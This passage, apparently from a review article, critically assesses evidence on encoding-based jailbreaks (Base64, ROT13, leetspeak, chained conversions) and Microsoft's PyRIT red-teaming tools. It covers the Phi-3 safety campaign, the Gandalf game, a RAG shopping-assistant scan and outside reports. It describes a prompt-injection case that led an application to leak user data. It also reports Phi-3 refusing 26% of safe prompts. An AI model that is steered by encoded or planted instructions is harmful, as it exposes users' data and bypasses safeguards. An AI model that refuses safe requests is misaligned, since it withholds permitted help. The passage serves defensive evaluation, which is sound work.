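| Phi-3.5-MoE | 17% → 0% | 63% → 13% | 20% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% → 4% | 24% → 26% | 15% → 13% |

The rewrite worked well on most models but did little for Llama-3-8B. It was also less effective against formats that programmers use every day. When asked for YAML, a format for configuration files, GPT-4.1 mini leaked in 96% of cases before the rewrite and 63% after it. A test limited to ciphers would have missed the larger leak. Sahu and colleagues measured only leaks, so it is unknown whether the stricter instructions also make a model refuse legitimate requests to reformat text.

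## What reports from red-teaming operations show

Working red teams test whole products, including their filters, databases and interfaces, and their reports are the best source on which techniques testers use in practice. It is hard to tell from these reports what any one converter adds, because testers who are looking for failures combine methods and rarely run controls, whereas laboratory experiments try to isolate one technique at a time. Most of the reports that mention PyRIT also come from Microsoft, which makes the toolkit and offers a commercial service built on it.

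### The Phi-3 campaign

Microsoft's most detailed account concerns Phi-3, a family of small language models that it released in April 2024. The models have between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft trained them through a "break-fix" cycle. The training team collected examples of safe responses, trained the models on them and used automated benchmarks to pick a candidate. The AI Red Team, which worked independently of the trainers, then attacked the candidate and reported its failures. It looked for harms including phishing, hate speech, and sexual and violent content. The trainers prepared new examples to correct the failures, and the cycle started again.

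The testers imitated low-skilled adversaries, who ask for harmful content directly, and intermediate adversaries, who try to get around the safeguards using only tricks that are easy to find. They imitated each kind in both single messages and conversations.

| Adversary | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | A direct request in English | GPT-4, run through PyRIT, asks for harmful content over several turns |
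| Intermediate | The same requests in Base64, leetspeak or ROT13, or inside a publicly known jailbreak | Testers get the model to say "yes" several times before the real request, or escalate gradually by hand |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. One of the four scenarios covered both the encodings and the public jailbreaks. The team ran the same tests on three open models from other companies, Gemma-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3. PyRIT scored the responses automatically, and the testers checked the scores and corrected any errors.

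After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft breaks the results down by type of harm but not by technique, so they don't show whether the models got better at handling encoded prompts. The testers sent requests both in plain English and in encoded form, but Microsoft did not publish the comparison between the two, which is needed to measure the effect of an encoding.

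The 75% may also overstate the benefit of the training. The trainers had prepared some of their examples to fix problems that the red team reported, so the red team's prompts were a relatively easy test. A model can also become safer partly by refusing more of everything. On XSTest, a public benchmark, the final 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 26% of the safe ones. Llama 3 refused 82% of the unsafe prompts and 2% of the safe ones.

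Sarabamoun's 94% success rate for encodings against Phi-3 Mini is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier testing of Base64, leetspeak and ROT13, unless garbled responses inflated the rate. It would be easier to tell if Microsoft had published a success rate for each encoding.

### The password game

The project's own paper, *PyRIT*, includes a trial against Gandalf, a public game made by the security company Lakera. The player tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password, and the defences become stronger at each level. The PyRIT team had GPT-4o play levels 1 to 4 and write its own messages.

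The team credits converters with evading deny-lists, which are lists of words that a filter blocks. The claim is plausible, but the paper's transcripts show GPT-4o trying to persuade the chatbot, so they are evidence about using a second model to write prompts. To test the claim, the team would have had to send the same messages with and without encoding to a chatbot protected by a deny-list.

### Which tests are worth running

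By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team's paper, reports that larger models can often understand Base64 or ASCII art, while a smaller model may not understand them at all. The team calls such a model "capability constrained" and thinks testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources.

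This fits the laboratory results on decoding. It also casts doubt on part of the Phi-3 campaign, in which the same team sent prompts encoded in Base64 and ROT13 to models with as few as 3.8 billion parameters. One of the comparison models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, may not have been able to read either encoding.

A model's size is only a rough guide to what it can decode, so it is safer to check each model with harmless encoded text. Testers should repeat the check when the developer replaces the model. They should also check the whole application, because a small model that can't decode Base64 alone may be able to do so by running code.

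The red team also found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and sometimes better. A gradient-based attack uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt will push the model towards the answer the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial providers do not give. Encoding a prompt takes far less computing power, so the finding is a reason to try converters early.

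The paper does not show that encoding converters work, because none of its five case studies uses a text encoding. The closest one tests a model that accepts images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions on a picture, so the form of the request affected whether it complied, as with Base64.

In another operation, testers found a weakness that a test of the model alone would miss. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material that the application would read, which led it to write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave the testers private user data.

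Team members Tori Westerhoff and Roman Lutz discussed this work in an August 2025 Talk Python interview, *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*. Lutz recommended testing through the interface that customers use, because a tester who calls the model directly may reach a different version. According to the interview's summary, which gives no rate, converters get past filters "surprisingly often".

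### A packaged version for developers

PyRIT requires programming and some knowledge of attacks. For developers who have little time for either, Microsoft offers the AI Red Teaming Agent, a preview service in the platform now called Microsoft Foundry. The developer names a target and chooses the risks and attack strategies. The service then supplies the prompts, converts them with PyRIT and has a language model judge the responses.

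By default, the service uses ten prompts for each of four risks: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. It sends all 40 in plain text before trying any conversion. The developer can choose any of the six encodings described earlier, or others such as leetspeak, reversed text and URL encoding, and can chain two strategies. Microsoft used Base64 followed by ROT13 as an example when it launched the service. Many targets would probably fail to read text encoded in that order, because they would have to reverse the ROT13 before decoding the Base64.

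Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* sorts the strategies into three tiers by the effort they require from an attacker:

| Tier | What the attacker needs | Default strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Little effort, such as a fixed encoding | Base64, reversed text, Morse |
| Moderate | Another resource, such as a second language model | Rewriting the request in the past tense |
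| Difficult | Significant resources, or a combination of strategies | Past tense followed by Base64 |

By default, each prompt is sent in plain text and in five converted versions, so the 40 prompts become 240 requests. The tiers do not rank strategies by how well they work. A success in the easy tier may be more worrying, because more people could repeat it.

In late 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. The new tests check, for example, whether an agent leaks sensitive data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document.

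Microsoft lists several limits. The agent tests use mock tools and synthetic sensitive data that does not represent what a real system would hold. The tests contain only adversarial requests, so they cannot measure how often a safeguard hinders ordinary users. The judging model's results can vary between runs and include false positives, so Microsoft advises developers to review them before acting. The version that runs on a developer's own computer handles only single text messages.

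False positives can greatly inflate a low success rate. Microsoft's *Foundry Scenarios*, which documents a version of these tests in PyRIT, reports 87.85% accuracy for the scorer in its sample run. The accompanying precision and recall figures imply that the scorer marks about one failed attack in eight as a success. If that rate held elsewhere, it would report a success rate of about 12% for a target that had resisted every attack. Lutz said in the interview that "the last thing you want is something like an 80% accurate score."

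A correct score can also mislead. In a sample result from Microsoft's instructions, the target receives a Base64 question about a file's contents and replies, also in Base64, that it cannot access the file. The judge records a refusal. The attack did fail, but the target decoded the question and cited lack of access rather than safety.

### A scan of a shopping assistant

In *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, Fox (2025) used the service on a sample retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) application that answers questions about products in a fictional outdoor shop. The application searches a product database and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. Fox, who works at Microsoft, ran the scan with three different models.

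| Model | Where it ran | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Microsoft's cloud, behind a content filter | 0% |
| llama3.1:8b | Ollama, software for running models locally | 2% |
| hermes3:3b | Ollama | 12.5% |

Fox chose the Hermes model because its makers describe it as "neutrally-aligned", and expected it to be easier to attack. Seven of the 56 attacks on it succeeded, and the success rate rose from the easy tier to the difficult one. With so few attempts, that pattern could easily be due to chance.

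A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a small sample, a suitable choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For two successes in 24 attempts, this gives 0.141 ± 0.118, or roughly 2% to 26%.

| Tier | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
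|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 24 | 8% | 2% to 26% |
| Moderate | 2 of 16 | 13% | 3% to 36% |
| Difficult | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7% to 43% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the tiers. If the easy and difficult strategies were equally effective, and five successes were spread at random over their 40 attempts, three or more would fall in the difficult tier about 31% of the time. The formula also treats the attempts as independent. If several were versions of the same question, as the service's method suggests, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

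One of the three successes in the difficult tier is doubtful. The request was about making a gun, and the assistant recommended a GPS navigator while noting that it was unsuitable. The judging model counted this as a success because the assistant had tried to answer. Without this case, the difficult tier has two successes in 16, the same as the moderate tier. Fox deliberately published the tamest examples, so the other successes may be clearer.

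The scan provides even less evidence about encodings. For the difficult strategy, Fox combined the past tense with URL encoding because these had been the two most successful strategies in earlier scans. URL encoding mainly changes spaces and punctuation, so "cut down a tree" becomes "cut%20down%20a%20tree", which a model hardly needs to decode. Fox also gives no separate success rate for plain-text prompts, so it is unclear whether the conversions helped.

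The 0% for gpt-4o-mini has several possible explanations. Fox reports that the content filter caught many of the attacks, and that PyRIT had converted most of those it missed. This is some evidence that conversion helped prompts get past the filter, though Fox gives no counts. The judge considered none of the model's responses to the remaining prompts harmful. Fox credits the model's safety training and would expect 0% even without the filter.

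That may be right, but the scan can't confirm it. The filter stopped many prompts before the model could respond, so nobody knows whether the model would have refused them. It is also unclear whether the model understood the prompts that got through. In the experiments by Maskey and colleagues, GPT-4o mini failed to recover most Morse and Atbash texts. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to send the same prompts with the filter on and off, record which ones the filter blocked, and measure how well the model decodes harmless text.

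The Llama model's 2% has the same weakness. Fox was a little surprised by how well the model did and again credits safety training, but the same model could not decode Base64 or ROT13 in the tests by Orgad and colleagues. The difference between 0% and 2% is also tiny. If all three scans had 56 attempts, 2% would be a single success, and a scan with no successes would be compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 6%.

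Two of Fox's colleagues, Arkalgud and Kanazawa (2025), presented further scans at a conference in *AI Red Teaming Agent*. They reported no successes in 160 attempts against an application that used GPT-4o with a content filter. For GPT-4.1 with all external filters removed, the success rate was 25% for violence and 20% for difficult attacks, and in one success the model decoded an encoded prompt. Filters may explain much of the difference, but the two scans used different models and one went through an application, so they do not isolate the filter's effect either.

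### Reports from outside Microsoft

Independent evidence from 2026 is limited. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, rates the toolkit's converter chains as ready for production use and highly effective, citing the number of combinations they can cover. It gives no success rates for individual encodings. It also notes that PyRIT examines an agent's text responses and cannot observe whether the agent actually used a tool. The review concludes that PyRIT needs an expert to choose the attacks and interpret the results.

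In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested proprietary models for the network company Cisco, using both single messages and longer conversations. The models ranked differently under the two methods, and Conley and Chang warn that single-message success rates alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on. A developer who compares models only by their responses to one-off Base64 prompts could therefore choose the wrong one.

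The most relevant figures come from *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). The three work for Dreadnode, which has its own red-teaming product, and Dheekonda also co-wrote the PyRIT paper, so their report is only partly independent. Their system attacked Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals. A second model wrote and refined the prompts, and the system either left them unchanged or applied one of four transformations, including Base64.

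Base64-encoded prompts succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 80% for unchanged prompts. Two transformations that gave the model a role or a false context reached 100%. Dheekonda and colleagues interpret the Base64 result as a sign that the model has some resistance to encodings, but the model may instead have misread some of the prompts. They do not give the number of attempts for each transformation. If the 674 attacks were evenly divided, each transformation had about 135, and a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

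The definition of success is also loose. The overall rate of 85% matches the 573 results that the system logged as findings, but the system classified only 401 attacks as full successes and 20 as partial ones, together 62% of all attacks. The other 152 findings must therefore be responses that the system had labelled as refusals. If the rates for each transformation use the same definition, the 75% and 80% figures are probably too high.
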